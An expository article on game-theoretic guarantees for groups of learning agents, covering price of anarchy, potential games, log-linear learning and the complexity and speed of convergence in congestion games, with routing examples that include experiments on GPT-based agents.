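# Game-theoretic guarantees on the collective outcomes of learning agents

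## What it means to bound a group's outcome without simulating it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Theorems in one branch, much of which dates from the late 1990s or later, establish limits on how badly a group of self-interested agents can do as a whole while each one learns and adjusts. The agents may be drivers, bidders, firms or software programs. No one needs to observe or simulate them to know that the limit holds.

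Suppose a thousand commuters choose every morning between two identical roads. A road that n of them use takes 20 + 80n/1000 minutes, so the trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road. One way to predict their average trip time is to simulate them. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports smaller simulations with the same kind of road and 50 agents, each a separate call to a GPT language model. Agents that knew only their own recent trips switched roads almost in unison every morning, and a typical run averaged 96 minutes. When all of them also received a tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before, the average fell to 64. With a one-sentence warning added that many other drivers would probably follow the tip, about 96% of the agents settled on one road, and the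 average rose to 95. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62.

These are facts about particular runs. One sentence in a prompt made a 30-minute difference, and learning the effect of an untested message would require a new experiment.

The other way is to prove something about every run at once. If a fraction p of the town takes the first road, the average trip lasts 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes, so it must be between 60 and 100 minutes however the commuters behave. This guarantee is weak. We can prove a stronger one if we assume that the town settles into a state where no commuter could save time by switching roads alone. With 501 cars on one road and 499 on the other, a driver on the fuller road spends 60.08 minutes and could cut that to 60 by switching. More uneven splits leave even more to gain. The town can therefore settle only at 500 cars on each road, where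 the average trip is exactly 60 minutes. This argument covers every such settled state without a simulation, but it doesn't show whether the town ever reaches one.

The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, and as far as anyone knows the only way to learn this is to run it. A theorem that bounds a group's outcome in advance derives the bound without simulation, which is the kind of derivation that weak emergence rules out.

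Bedau's definition applies to one property of a system at a time, so a group of learning agents can meet it for one property and not for another. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) studies a standard learning process in which actions that do better than average gain probability. It proves that in two-player games this process can imitate essentially any smooth dynamical system, including the "butterfly" attractor of chaos theory. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that for some of these games no algorithm can decide in general whether play will ever reach a given set of states, though it adds that this may well not hold for a specific game. The path of play can therefore be as hard to predict as anything in the Game of Life. Yet along that same path, each agent's average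 regret, which measures how much worse it did than its best single fixed action would have done, provably goes to zero.

### Games, equilibria and the price of anarchy

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of strategies for each agent, and a rule that assigns every agent a cost for every combination of strategies. *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) describes a small game played by students in Bonn. Eighteen players each choose between a main road and a side road. When n players use a road, the trip takes 6 + 2n minutes on the main road or 12 + 3n minutes on the side road. Each player's strategy is a choice of road, and the social cost is the sum of all players' travel times.

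Suppose 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road. Both roads then take 30 minutes, and the social cost is 540. A driver who switched to the side road would be the seventh there and take 33 minutes, and one who switched to the main road would be the thirteenth there and take 32. So everyone is playing a best response, the action with the lowest cost for an agent given what the others do. A state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy is a Nash equilibrium, and this one is pure because nobody randomises.

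The group could do better than this. If one driver moved from the main road to the side road, 11 people would spend 28 minutes and 7 would spend 33, for a total of 539. That split wouldn't last among self-interested drivers, because anyone on the side road could get back to 30 minutes by returning to the main road. Self-interest therefore adds one minute to the group's total, bringing it to 540.

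The price of anarchy expresses such a loss as the ratio of the worst equilibrium's social cost to the lowest possible social cost. Here it is 540/539, or about 1.002, if one counts only pure equilibria. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) introduced the measure, at first called the "coordination ratio", in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst because they wanted to know what a system loses when nobody coordinates it, and agents without a coordinator cannot ensure that they reach the best equilibrium.

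Some games have no pure equilibrium. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, which Roughgarden's *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory* uses to introduce randomised play. Whatever moves the two players make, at least one of them would rather have played something else. If rock meets paper, for example, the player with rock would rather have played scissors. But if both players pick each move with probability one third, each has an expected payoff of zero and neither can raise it by changing strategy alone, so they are in a mixed Nash equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise.

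Randomising can make the outcome worse, though. The Bonn game also has an equilibrium in which each driver takes the main road with probability 58/85. Each driver's expected trip is then 31.2 minutes, and the expected social cost is about 4% above the optimum, compared with 0.2% for the pure equilibria. A price of anarchy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which equilibria it covers.

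Both road examples are congestion games, in which agents choose sets of resources and the cost of each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Here the resources are stretches of road, and a strategy is a whole route. An atomic congestion game has finitely many agents, who each have a non-negligible effect on costs. In Bonn, one more driver adds two or three minutes to everyone's trip on that road. A nonatomic game replaces them with a continuum of agents whose individual effects are negligible, so traffic behaves like a fluid. The thousand commuters nearly fit this model already, since one car adds about five seconds. Switching to a nonatomic game can slightly change the optimum used as the benchmark. In a fluid version of the Bonn game, the equilibrium is still 12 and 6, but the optimum shifts to 11.4 and 6.6, which is impossible with 18 whole drivers.

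### The form of a guarantee

A full guarantee about learning agents states that, for every game in a class, every learning rule in a class and every starting point, some group quantity stays within a given bound after a given time. Many theorems supply only part of this. For instance, a bound on the price of anarchy assumes that the agents have reached an equilibrium, and doesn't specify a learning rule or a time. With a full guarantee, the analyst doesn't need to know which game in the class is being played, which of the learning rules the agents use or where they start, but covering more cases can weaken the bound.

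Real travel-time formulas are uncertain and change with roadworks, but a bound for a whole class of games requires only that the true game belongs to the class. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a typical bound. In every congestion game whose costs are affine (a fixed part plus a part proportional to the number of users), the total cost of a pure equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum. Applying this bound doesn't require knowing the map or the number of agents. However, it must cover the worst game in the class, and some affine games do reach 5/2. For affine games in which every agent picks one link from the same set of parallel links, the bound for pure equilibria drops to 4/3. The Bonn game belongs to this smaller class, but its actual ratio is 1.002, which shows that a correct general bound can still be a poor forecast for a particular game.

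The requirement that a bound hold for every learning rule in a class matters most when the agents are opaque or might be replaced. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) lists four of the families of rules that transport researchers use: travellers may switch only to the route that had the lowest cost last time, move from any route to a lower-cost one, imitate others by favouring routes that are both low-cost and popular, or shift towards routes that beat the current average. A theorem about one family is of limited use when the agents follow another. A class can also be defined by the agents' results rather than their mechanism. Roughgarden, for example, bounds the average cost of any sequence of play in which every agent has low regret, whatever the reason.

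Bounding a group's outcome without simulating it still requires someone to check that the agents belong to the class the theorem covers, because the theorem can't establish that. In the 50-agent road game, every pure equilibrium takes 60 minutes per agent, and the equilibrium in which agents flip coins independently averages 60.8. The warned GPT agents stayed at 95. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road spends 95.2 minutes and could cut that to 26.4 by being the only one to switch. Ezaki and colleagues found that few did, even when the runs went on to round 100. The equilibrium calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply to agents that pass up a saving of 69 minutes.

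Nearly all the agents without a tip moved each morning to the road that had been faster the day before, which is close to a best response to the previous day's traffic. In games of this kind, best responses lead to a pure equilibrium when agents move one at a time. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (2025) relies on this standard result in a study of 18 language-model agents. But the agents without a tip moved simultaneously, and the crowd went back and forth between the roads. The definition of a class of learning rules therefore has to include the order in which agents move.

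If a guarantee holds from every starting point, nobody has to know or arrange how the agents begin. It also holds again after a disturbance, because the state just after the disturbance is another starting point. But the bound has to cover every equilibrium the agents might reach. In Bonn this doesn't weaken the bound as long as they reach a pure equilibrium, because all 18,564 ways to choose the six people on the side road have the same social cost. In other games it can weaken the bound considerably. Suppose two agents each choose one of two identical links, and the delay on a link equals its number of users. If they take different links, each waits one unit. If each tosses a coin, that is also an equilibrium, and each expects to wait one and a half units. A bound that covers both equilibria can't be lower than 3/2, even for a pair who would have taken different links on the first day.

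The group quantity needs the same scrutiny, because a total doesn't show how the burden is divided. In rooms with 15 GPT agents and 5 people, all of whom received the tip and warning, Ezaki and colleagues measured an average trip of 71 minutes, but the people averaged 44 and the agents 80. A bound on the overall average would still have held if those two figures had been swapped.

### Does play settle, how fast, and how good is the result?

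People often conflate these questions under the word "convergence", but their answers can differ completely. The students in Bonn played for 200 rounds. The number of drivers on the side road averaged 5.98 in sessions where people saw only their own travel time and 6.06 where they saw the times for both roads, almost exactly the six of the pure equilibrium. But play never settled, and the number fluctuated throughout each session with a standard deviation of between 1.5 and 2 drivers. The outcome was still good, since the means and standard deviations that Selten and colleagues report imply a social cost of roughly 555 minutes a round, about 3% above the minimum.

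By contrast, the warned GPT agents settled close to the worst outcome the game allows. The agents without a tip neither settled nor reached a good outcome. So proving whether a population converges does not by itself show whether its outcome is good.

Even when an equilibrium exists and agents are certain to reach it eventually, doing so may take more rounds than anyone will ever play. Nash's theorem gives no method for finding an equilibrium. Computing a mixed equilibrium is intractable in general, and for some games even finding a pure one is intractable. Simple learning rules therefore can't always find equilibria quickly, because simulating the learners would then be a fast way to compute equilibria.

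A price of anarchy bound that covers only equilibria is of little use for agents who never reach one. Roughgarden raises this problem for the whole field and responds with bounds that require only that agents have low regret. These bounds also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, a looser kind of equilibrium in which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Simple learning rules can reach such equilibria fairly quickly, and the bounds hold even if play oscillates forever.

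## Why one-at-a-time improvement must stop in potential games

Agents in a congestion game do reach a pure equilibrium if they take turns and switch only when switching lowers their own cost. The argument comes from Robert Rosenthal's *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973), which attaches a single number, the potential, to each state of the game. For each resource, add its cost with one user, its cost with two users, and so on up to its current number of users. Then add up these sums over all resources:

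Φ = Σ_r [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)]

Here c_r(k) is the cost to each user of resource r when k agents use it, and n_r is the current number of users. The potential is the total cost the agents would incur if they arrived one after another and each agent's cost were fixed on arrival, regardless of how many came later.

Suppose one agent leaves resource r for resource q. The sum for r loses its last term, c_r(n_r), which was the agent's cost at r. The sum for q gains the term c_q(n_q + 1), which is the agent's cost at q. If strategies are whole routes, the sums change in the same way for every stretch of road the agent drops or adds, and stay the same for the stretches both routes share. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost.

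If every switch lowers the switching agent's own cost, every switch also lowers the potential, so the game can never return to an earlier state. There are only finitely many states, so the switching must stop. It can stop only in a state where no agent can lower its own cost by switching alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The proof works for any starting state and any order of turns. Agents don't have to find their best responses, because any reduction in cost is enough, and costs don't have to rise with the number of users.

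Take three drivers and two roads. Road A costs 2x when x drivers use it, and road B costs 3 + x.

| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Each pays on A | Each pays on B | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 18 |

If all three drivers start on A, each pays 6. One moves to B and pays 4, a saving of 2, and the potential falls from 12 to 10. Now nobody wants to move, because a driver on A would pay 5 on B, and the driver on B would pay 6 on A.

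### The potential is not the social cost

With one driver on A and two on B, the social cost is at its minimum of 12. One of the drivers on B can still reduce their own cost by 1 by moving to A. This move lowers the potential from 11 to 10 and leaves the social cost at 12.

An improving switch can also make the group worse off. In the Bonn game, suppose the drivers start at the split with the lowest total travel time. A driver who then moves to the main road saves 3 minutes, and the potential falls by 3. The 6 drivers who stay on the side road also save 3 minutes each, but the 11 already on the main road lose 2 each, so total travel time rises by 1 minute. The potential changes only by the mover's saving, so its steady fall guarantees that the drivers will eventually stop switching, but not that their total travel time will then be low.

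When each road has cost ax + b, where a and b are not negative, the potential lies between half the social cost and the full social cost. This is because n users of a road contribute an(n + 1)/2 + bn to the potential and an² + bn to the social cost. So the state with the lowest potential, which is always an equilibrium, has at most twice the optimal social cost. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018) gives a tight bound of about 1.577 for the best equilibrium with affine costs. But improvement may stop at a different equilibrium, where the potential is above its minimum but no single switch lowers it.

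### Exact and ordinal potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned Rosenthal's device into a general definition in *Potential Games* (1996). A game has an exact potential if a single function of the joint state changes by the same amount as the switching agent's cost whenever any one agent switches. An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as that cost. Suppose two drivers measure their costs in dollars, and a lost minute costs one driver a dollar and the other two dollars. Rosenthal's sum in minutes no longer matches the second driver's savings, but it still falls whenever either driver gains by switching, so improvement still has to stop.

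Rock-paper-scissors has neither kind of potential, because it has no pure equilibrium at which switching could stop. Improvement always stops in a finite game exactly when the game has a potential in a slightly looser sense, meaning a function that moves in one direction whenever an agent gains by switching. Milchtaich (1996) shows how to build such a function in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*. Each state's score is the number of states from which improving switches can lead to it. If improving switches never cycle, each one raises the score.

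Every congestion game has an exact potential, namely Rosenthal's. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is a congestion game after relabelling. When an agent switches actions, its cost and the potential change by the same amount, so its cost minus the potential is a remainder that depends only on the other agents' actions. Two sets of resources can reproduce the potential and the remainder separately. The first set has one resource for each joint state. An agent uses that resource whenever it plays its own part in the state, and the resource adds the state's potential to each agent's cost if all the agents use it, and nothing otherwise. Only the current state's resource is used by every agent, so this set adds exactly the current potential to each agent's cost. The second set has one resource for each agent and each combination of the others'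 actions. That agent always uses the resource, and any other agent uses it when it departs from the combination. The resource adds the remainder to the agent's cost only when it has a single user.

These invented resources are unlike roads. For ten agents with two actions each, the construction needs 1,024 resources of the first kind alone, and costs can be negative or fall as more agents use a resource. Results that hold for arbitrary costs, such as the one proved above, carry over through the equivalence, but bounds that require affine or increasing costs do not.

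### Noisy best responses and the lowest potential

Agents who sometimes make mistakes can escape a poor equilibrium. In log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, one randomly chosen agent at a time picks an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is calculated with the other agents' actions held fixed. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches a best response.

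Over time, the probability of finding the game in a given state becomes proportional to exp(−βΦ). For two states that differ only in one agent's action, the chance of moving from one to the other, divided by the chance of moving back, is exp(−β × the change in that agent's cost). With an exact potential, the change in the agent's cost equals the change in Φ. So if the states have probabilities proportional to exp(−βΦ), the flow between them is equal in both directions, and the distribution does not change.

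In the three-driver game, three of the eight states are equilibria, one for each driver who might be alone on B. Under random play, the game is in one of these states 37.5% of the time. Under log-linear learning, the share is about 71% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β grows further, the share of time spent at the lowest potential approaches 100%. Play never stops, so *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) describes the guarantee in terms of the percentage of time spent where the potential is best. Convergence can also be very slow. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) notes that the worst-case time is exponential in the number of agents.

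The outcome with the best potential may not give the group the highest total payoff. Suppose two agents each choose between a solo project, which pays 3 whatever the other does, and a joint project, which pays each of them 4 if both choose it and pays 0 to an agent who chooses it alone. It is an equilibrium for both to work solo or for both to choose the joint project. The potential, measured so that higher is better, is 2 when both work solo, 0 when both choose the joint project and −1 when they differ. At β = 3, log-linear learning keeps both agents on solo projects 99.7% of the time, which gives them a total payoff of 6 when the joint project would give them 8. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the general pattern: noisy independent learners select the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, roughly the safer choice for an agent unsure what the other will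 do, over the one that pays everyone more.

An ordinal potential isn't enough for this selection result, because the balance between neighbouring states requires the change in potential to equal the change in the revising agent's payoff. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) proves that beyond exact potential games, the process can fail to select the state with the highest potential. The result also depends on which agents may revise at the same time, and Alós-Ferrer and Netzer later called the original selection theorem "a knife-edge result".

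### Designing payoffs so that a potential exists

A designer can make welfare an exact potential by setting each agent's payoff to its marginal contribution, which is the group's welfare with the agent present minus the welfare if it were absent. When an agent switches actions, the welfare without it stays the same, so its payoff changes by exactly the change in welfare. Every switch that raises an agent's payoff therefore raises the group's welfare.

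Suppose two drones can each watch one of two sites, worth 10 and 4, and a second drone at the same site adds nothing. If drones at the same site split its value, both go to the site worth 10. Each receives 5 there and would receive only 4 by moving, so both stay and the group gets 10. Under marginal-contribution payoffs, two drones at the site worth 10 each receive 0, because the other would cover it anyway. One of them then moves to the other site and receives 4, which raises welfare to 14. Splitting the value also gives this game an exact potential, but that potential is 15 when both drones watch the site worth 10 and 14 when they separate, so it is higher for the worse outcome.

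Even with well-designed payoffs, agents can get stuck. Suppose one drone can watch a site worth 10 or a site worth 6, and a second drone can watch the same site worth 10 or another worth 1. If the first watches the site worth 10 and the second watches the one worth 1, welfare is 11. Either drone would lower welfare by switching alone, but if both switched, welfare would be 16. Log-linear learning would eventually spend most of its time in this better arrangement, because here the arrangement that maximizes the potential also maximizes welfare.

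Giving every agent the whole group's welfare as its payoff would produce the same potential. But in a group of a thousand, each agent's payoff would then change mostly because of what the other 999 did. For this reason, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* argues for subtracting the part of welfare that doesn't depend on the agent, which removes much of the noise and makes the payoff easier to learn from. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning widely use marginal contributions, under the name "wonderful life utility", to work out how much credit each agent deserves for a shared result.

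### Where the argument breaks

The proof assumes that only one agent moves at a time. If all three drivers start on road A, each pays 6 and expects to pay 4 on B. If they all switch at once, each pays 6 on B, and the potential rises from 12 to 15. Each now expects to pay 2 on A, so they all switch back. Every move is a best response to what the driver last saw, but the cycle never ends. A later section covers when smaller adjustments prevent this overshooting.

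Rosenthal's sum can also fail when agents differ in size. It adds up costs as if the agents had arrived one by one, and the order doesn't matter when they are interchangeable. But suppose a motorcycle of weight 1 and a truck of weight 2 share a road whose cost is the square of the total weight, and each arrival's cost is multiplied by its weight. The sum is 1×1 + 2×9 = 19 if the motorcycle arrives first and 2×4 + 1×9 = 17 if the truck does. A potential can't depend on the order of arrival, so this construction fails. If the cost equals the total weight instead, both orders give 7. That cost is affine, and *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) credits Fotakis and colleagues with proving in 2005 that weighted games with affine costs have a potential.

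When costs are not affine, a weighted congestion game may have no pure equilibrium, in which case one-at-a-time improvement never stops. Harks and Klimm (2012) showed in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* that, for three or more agents, continuous cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium for all weights if and only if they are all affine or all exponentials with the same growth rate. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that, without this guarantee, deciding whether a particular weighted game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard.

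Agents may also misjudge costs. If they all misjudge a road in the same way, they are in effect playing a different congestion game. Improvement still stops, but at an equilibrium of the game they believe they are playing, which may not be an equilibrium of the real game. Fixed personal biases don't prevent convergence either. If one driver always adds five minutes to the estimate for road B, we can add five minutes to the potential whenever that driver uses B, so that changes in the potential again exactly match changes in the driver's estimated cost. The proof fails when agents disagree about how fast costs grow with crowding.

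Milchtaich constructed an example with three agents and three links, X, Y and Z. If we convert the example into minutes, each agent's favourite link takes it 1 minute alone and 7 minutes when shared with one other agent, while its second choice takes 3 minutes alone and 6 when shared. No agent ever uses its remaining link. Agent 1 prefers Z and then Y, agent 2 prefers X and then Z, and agent 3 prefers Y and then X. Agent 1 starts on Y, and agents 2 and 3 start on X.

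| Agent that moves | Switch | Its cost before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y to Z | 3 → 1 |
| 2 | X to Z | 7 → 6 |
| 3 | X to Y | 3 → 1 |
| 1 | Z to Y | 7 → 6 |
| 2 | Z to X | 3 → 1 |
| 3 | Y to X | 7 → 6 |

Every switch is a best response, yet the sixth returns the agents to where they started. This can't happen with only two links. Milchtaich proved that even with more links, every game in which agents of equal weight each choose one link has a pure equilibrium, and some sequence of best responses leads to one from any state. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, and every agent that could gain always has at least some fixed chance of being chosen, the agents reach an equilibrium with probability 1. In the example, they would have reached one if agent 3 had moved second instead of agent 2. Each agent would then have had its favourite link to itself, with a delay of 1 minute.

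## How long convergence takes in congestion games

The proof that one-at-a-time improvement must stop puts only a weak limit on the number of switches. No state can occur twice, so the agents make fewer switches than the game has states. But 100 agents with two actions each have about 10³⁰ states, and visiting them all at a billion switches per second would take about 40 trillion years.

The potential gives a second limit on the number of switches. If all costs are whole numbers, each improving switch lowers the potential by at least 1. In the three-driver game, the potential is never above 15 or below 10, so the drivers can make at most five switches. This limit is useful when costs are small. But a 30-digit cost fits on one line, and with costs that large, the potential could fall in such small steps that convergence would take impractically long.

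Computer scientists usually call a procedure fast if it takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Exponential time grows by a constant factor with each added agent and soon becomes impractical. By this standard, improvement is fast in some congestion games and extremely slow in others.

### Equilibrium as a local search problem

Agents who take turns improving are carrying out a local search, which starts from any solution and repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring one until none exists. The class PLS ("polynomial local search") contains the local search problems in which one can quickly produce a first solution, compute a solution's value, and find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is in PLS. Here the solutions are states, neighbouring states differ in one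 agent's action, and the value to minimise is the potential.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a pure Nash equilibrium in a congestion game is PLS-complete. A fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS, including local-search versions of the travelling salesman problem. Researchers think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist.

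The simplest part of the proof turns a logical puzzle into a congestion game. In the puzzle, each variable is either true or false, and certain groups of three variables incur a penalty if all three have the same value. A solution is an assignment whose total penalty can't be lowered by changing a single variable. In the game, each variable becomes an agent, and each group becomes two resources, one for "true" and one for "false". An agent uses either the "true" resources of all its groups or the "false" ones. A resource imposes no penalty on one or two users, but if all three agents in the group use it, each incurs the group's penalty. An agent therefore lowers its own penalty by switching exactly when changing its variable would lower the total penalty in the puzzle, so any pure equilibrium gives a solution.

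PLS-completeness doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium. But Fabrikant and colleagues also showed that some games have starting states from which every path of improving switches to an equilibrium is exponentially long. This holds even if a coordinator picks who moves next and which improving switch they make, and it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about algorithms. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) explains how long sequences can arise when agents act like the digits of a binary counter. Each time a high digit switches, the costs change so that the lower digits gain by resetting and then count through all their combinations again. A 50-digit counter goes through about 10¹⁵ values.

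Predicting where the agents will stop is hard too. Finding an equilibrium that improving switches could reach from a given starting state is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. There is probably no general shortcut for following the agents step by step.

An equilibrium is easy to compute if all agents travel through a network from the same origin to the same destination. For n agents, Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with n parallel copies that hold one agent each. The first copy has the road's cost with one user, the second has its cost with two, and so on. Standard methods can quickly find the lowest-cost way to send all n agents through this enlarged network, and its total cost is the lowest possible potential. In the three-driver game, the copies of road A cost 2, 4 and 6, and those of road B cost 4, 5 and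 6. The three lowest costs are 2, 4 and 4, so two drivers take A and one takes B, which is the equilibrium with potential 10.

However, this computation is done centrally, and the agents may not find the result on their own. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that even these single-origin, single-destination networks can have starting states from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long.

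Finding a mixed equilibrium can't be harder than finding a pure one, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, but it is still intractable. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proved this in the sense that the problem is as hard as any problem in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD is the class that captures the search for fixed points of continuous functions, and finding a mixed equilibrium in a general game is complete for it. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) extended the result to road networks in which drivers have different origins and destinations and each road's delay is proportional to its number of users. The complexity of that case had been open since at least 2006.

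Both theorems concern exact equilibria. Babichenko and Rubinstein also study the related problem of following a smooth function downhill until it levels off. A rough answer to that problem is easy to compute, and the problem becomes hard only when the answer must be extremely precise.

### Swapping one resource at a time

Best responses always converge quickly in games where each agent chooses a single resource, such as the Bonn game. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking extended this result to games in which each agent's strategies form a matroid. In these games, all of an agent's strategies contain the same number of resources, and the agent can move from any strategy to any other by swapping one resource at a time, using only allowed strategies along the way. For example, an agent might choose any three of ten servers, or a set of links that connects every point of a network without forming a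 loop.

In such a game, n agents reach a pure equilibrium after at most n² · m · r best responses, where m is the number of resources and r is the size of the largest strategy. This bound does not depend on the costs.

The proof replaces costs with ranks. Each resource has at most n different costs, one for each number of users, so the whole game has at most nm. A cost's rank is its position when these are listed from lowest to highest. In a matroid game, a best response amounts to a set of one-for-one swaps in which no new resource costs more than the one it replaces and at least one costs less. Ranks preserve these comparisons, so a best response also lowers the agent's total rank. The potential, computed with ranks instead of costs, is a sum of at most nr numbers, none larger than nm. It is therefore at most n²mr, and every best response lowers it by at least 1.

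For the Bonn game, the bound is 18² · 2 · 1 = 648 best responses. The true maximum is 12, reached when all the drivers start on the side road.

The argument fails for routes through a network, because a driver may replace one road with two. Suppose the costs in a game are 3, 4, 5 and 10. A driver who leaves a direct road that costs 10 for a detour over roads that cost 4 and 5 saves 1, but the sum of the driver's ranks rises from 4 to 2 + 3 = 5. The binary counters are built from such exchanges. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that, once one discards strategies that are never worth using, no weaker condition on the agents' individual strategy sets can rule out exponentially long sequences. Even a small departure from the condition can make finding an equilibrium PLS-complete again, as it does when agents build loop-free networks from virtual connections that each run over several physical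 links.

### Ignoring small gains

Agents can also settle sooner if they ignore small savings. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no agent can cut its cost by more than a fraction ε by switching alone. Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, studied agents who switch only when they would save more than that. They assumed that the game is symmetric, meaning that all agents have the same strategies available, and that it satisfies a bounded-jump condition, meaning that one more user multiplies a resource's cost by at most a factor α. The bounded-jump condition is fairly mild, because it allows costs that double with every extra user.

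Suppose the agent with the largest percentage saving always moves next. If no agent's cost can exceed C and costs are whole numbers, the agents reach an ε-approximate equilibrium after at most

(nα/ε) · ln(nC)

switches, rounded up. With 100 agents, α = 2, a 10% threshold and costs of up to a million, the bound is about 37,000 switches. If costs can reach a trillion, it rises only to about 64,000.

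The proof shows that the agent who moves always has a fairly high cost. Any other agent could have switched to the mover's new strategy at a cost of at most α times the mover's new cost. Since that agent could not have saved a larger percentage by switching, its current cost is at most α times the mover's cost before the move. The mover's cost before the move is therefore at least 1/α of the highest cost in the game. The potential is at most the sum of all n agents' costs, so the mover's cost is at least 1/(αn) of the potential. By saving more than a fraction ε of this cost, the mover lowers the potential by more than a fraction ε/(αn). Because the potential is a whole number that shrinks by at least this fraction at every step, the number of steps is at most logarithmic in its starting value.

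Chien and Sinclair proved a similar bound for any order of moves, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as every agent gets a chance to move within each period of T steps. They also let agents have different thresholds for moving. An agent that ignores savings below 10% then has only a limited number of occasions to move, even if the others move for any gain, however small. But in one example, such an agent can't gain enough to move until the others have made exponentially many switches.

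These bounds apply to some games in which finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete, but they depend on symmetry. If agents have different strategies available, an agent with a high cost may be unable to copy the agent that moves, and a long series of switches by agents with low costs may barely reduce the potential. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (Skopalik and Vöcking, 2008) shows that, without symmetry, even finding a state in which no agent can cut its cost by a factor of α is PLS-complete, for any α computable in polynomial time.

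*Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for games with linear costs. It quickly finds a state in which no agent can improve its cost by much more than a factor of 2. An agent in that state might still be able to cut a 60-minute trip to just over 30 minutes. The result doesn't show that agents moving on their own would reach such a state.

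### Copying other agents

So far the agents have moved one at a time, with full knowledge of their options. Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, analysed agents who all move at once and learn about routes only from each other. In each round, every agent does the following:

1. It picks another agent at random and looks at that agent's route.
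2. It works out how much it would save on that route if nobody else moved.
3. If the saving is above a small threshold, it switches with probability (λ/d) × (saving ÷ current delay), and otherwise stays.

Here λ is a small constant, and d bounds the elasticity of the delays, which is the percentage by which a delay grows when the number of users grows by 1%. For a delay proportional to the fourth power of the number of users, d is 4.

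Dividing by d prevents overshooting. Suppose nearly everyone uses a road that always takes 100 minutes, while a few drivers use one that currently takes 90 and whose delay grows with the fourth power of its traffic. On average, about one driver samples each user of the faster road. If each of these drivers switches with probability 10/100, traffic on the faster road grows by about 10%, and its delay jumps from 90 minutes to about 132. Dividing the probability by d = 4 reduces the growth in traffic to about 2.5%, and the delay rises to about 99 minutes, just below the other road's. The constant λ reduces the switching probability further, to allow for rounds in which more drivers switch than expected.

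With this damping, the potential falls on average in every round until no agent can gain more than the threshold by copying another. Reaching that point exactly can take very long, so the main theorem concerns approximate stability. A state is approximately stable if at most a fraction δ of the agents have delays more than a fraction ε above or below the average, apart from a small allowance equal to the switching threshold. The expected number of rounds before the agents first reach such a state is at most proportional to

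(d/(ε²δ)) · log(Φ_start/Φ_min),

where Φ_start is the initial potential and Φ_min the lowest possible one. While too many agents are far from the average, each round lowers the potential by at least a fixed fraction on average, and this fraction doesn't depend on the number of agents. For polynomial delays, the population enters the bound only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand agents to a million at most doubles it.

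The formula leaves out a constant that may be large, since one step of the proof requires λ to be below about 1/6,000. Even with d = 1, an agent that could halve its delay by switching would then do so with probability below 1/12,000. The theorem is therefore much better evidence about how convergence time grows with the population than about the actual number of rounds.

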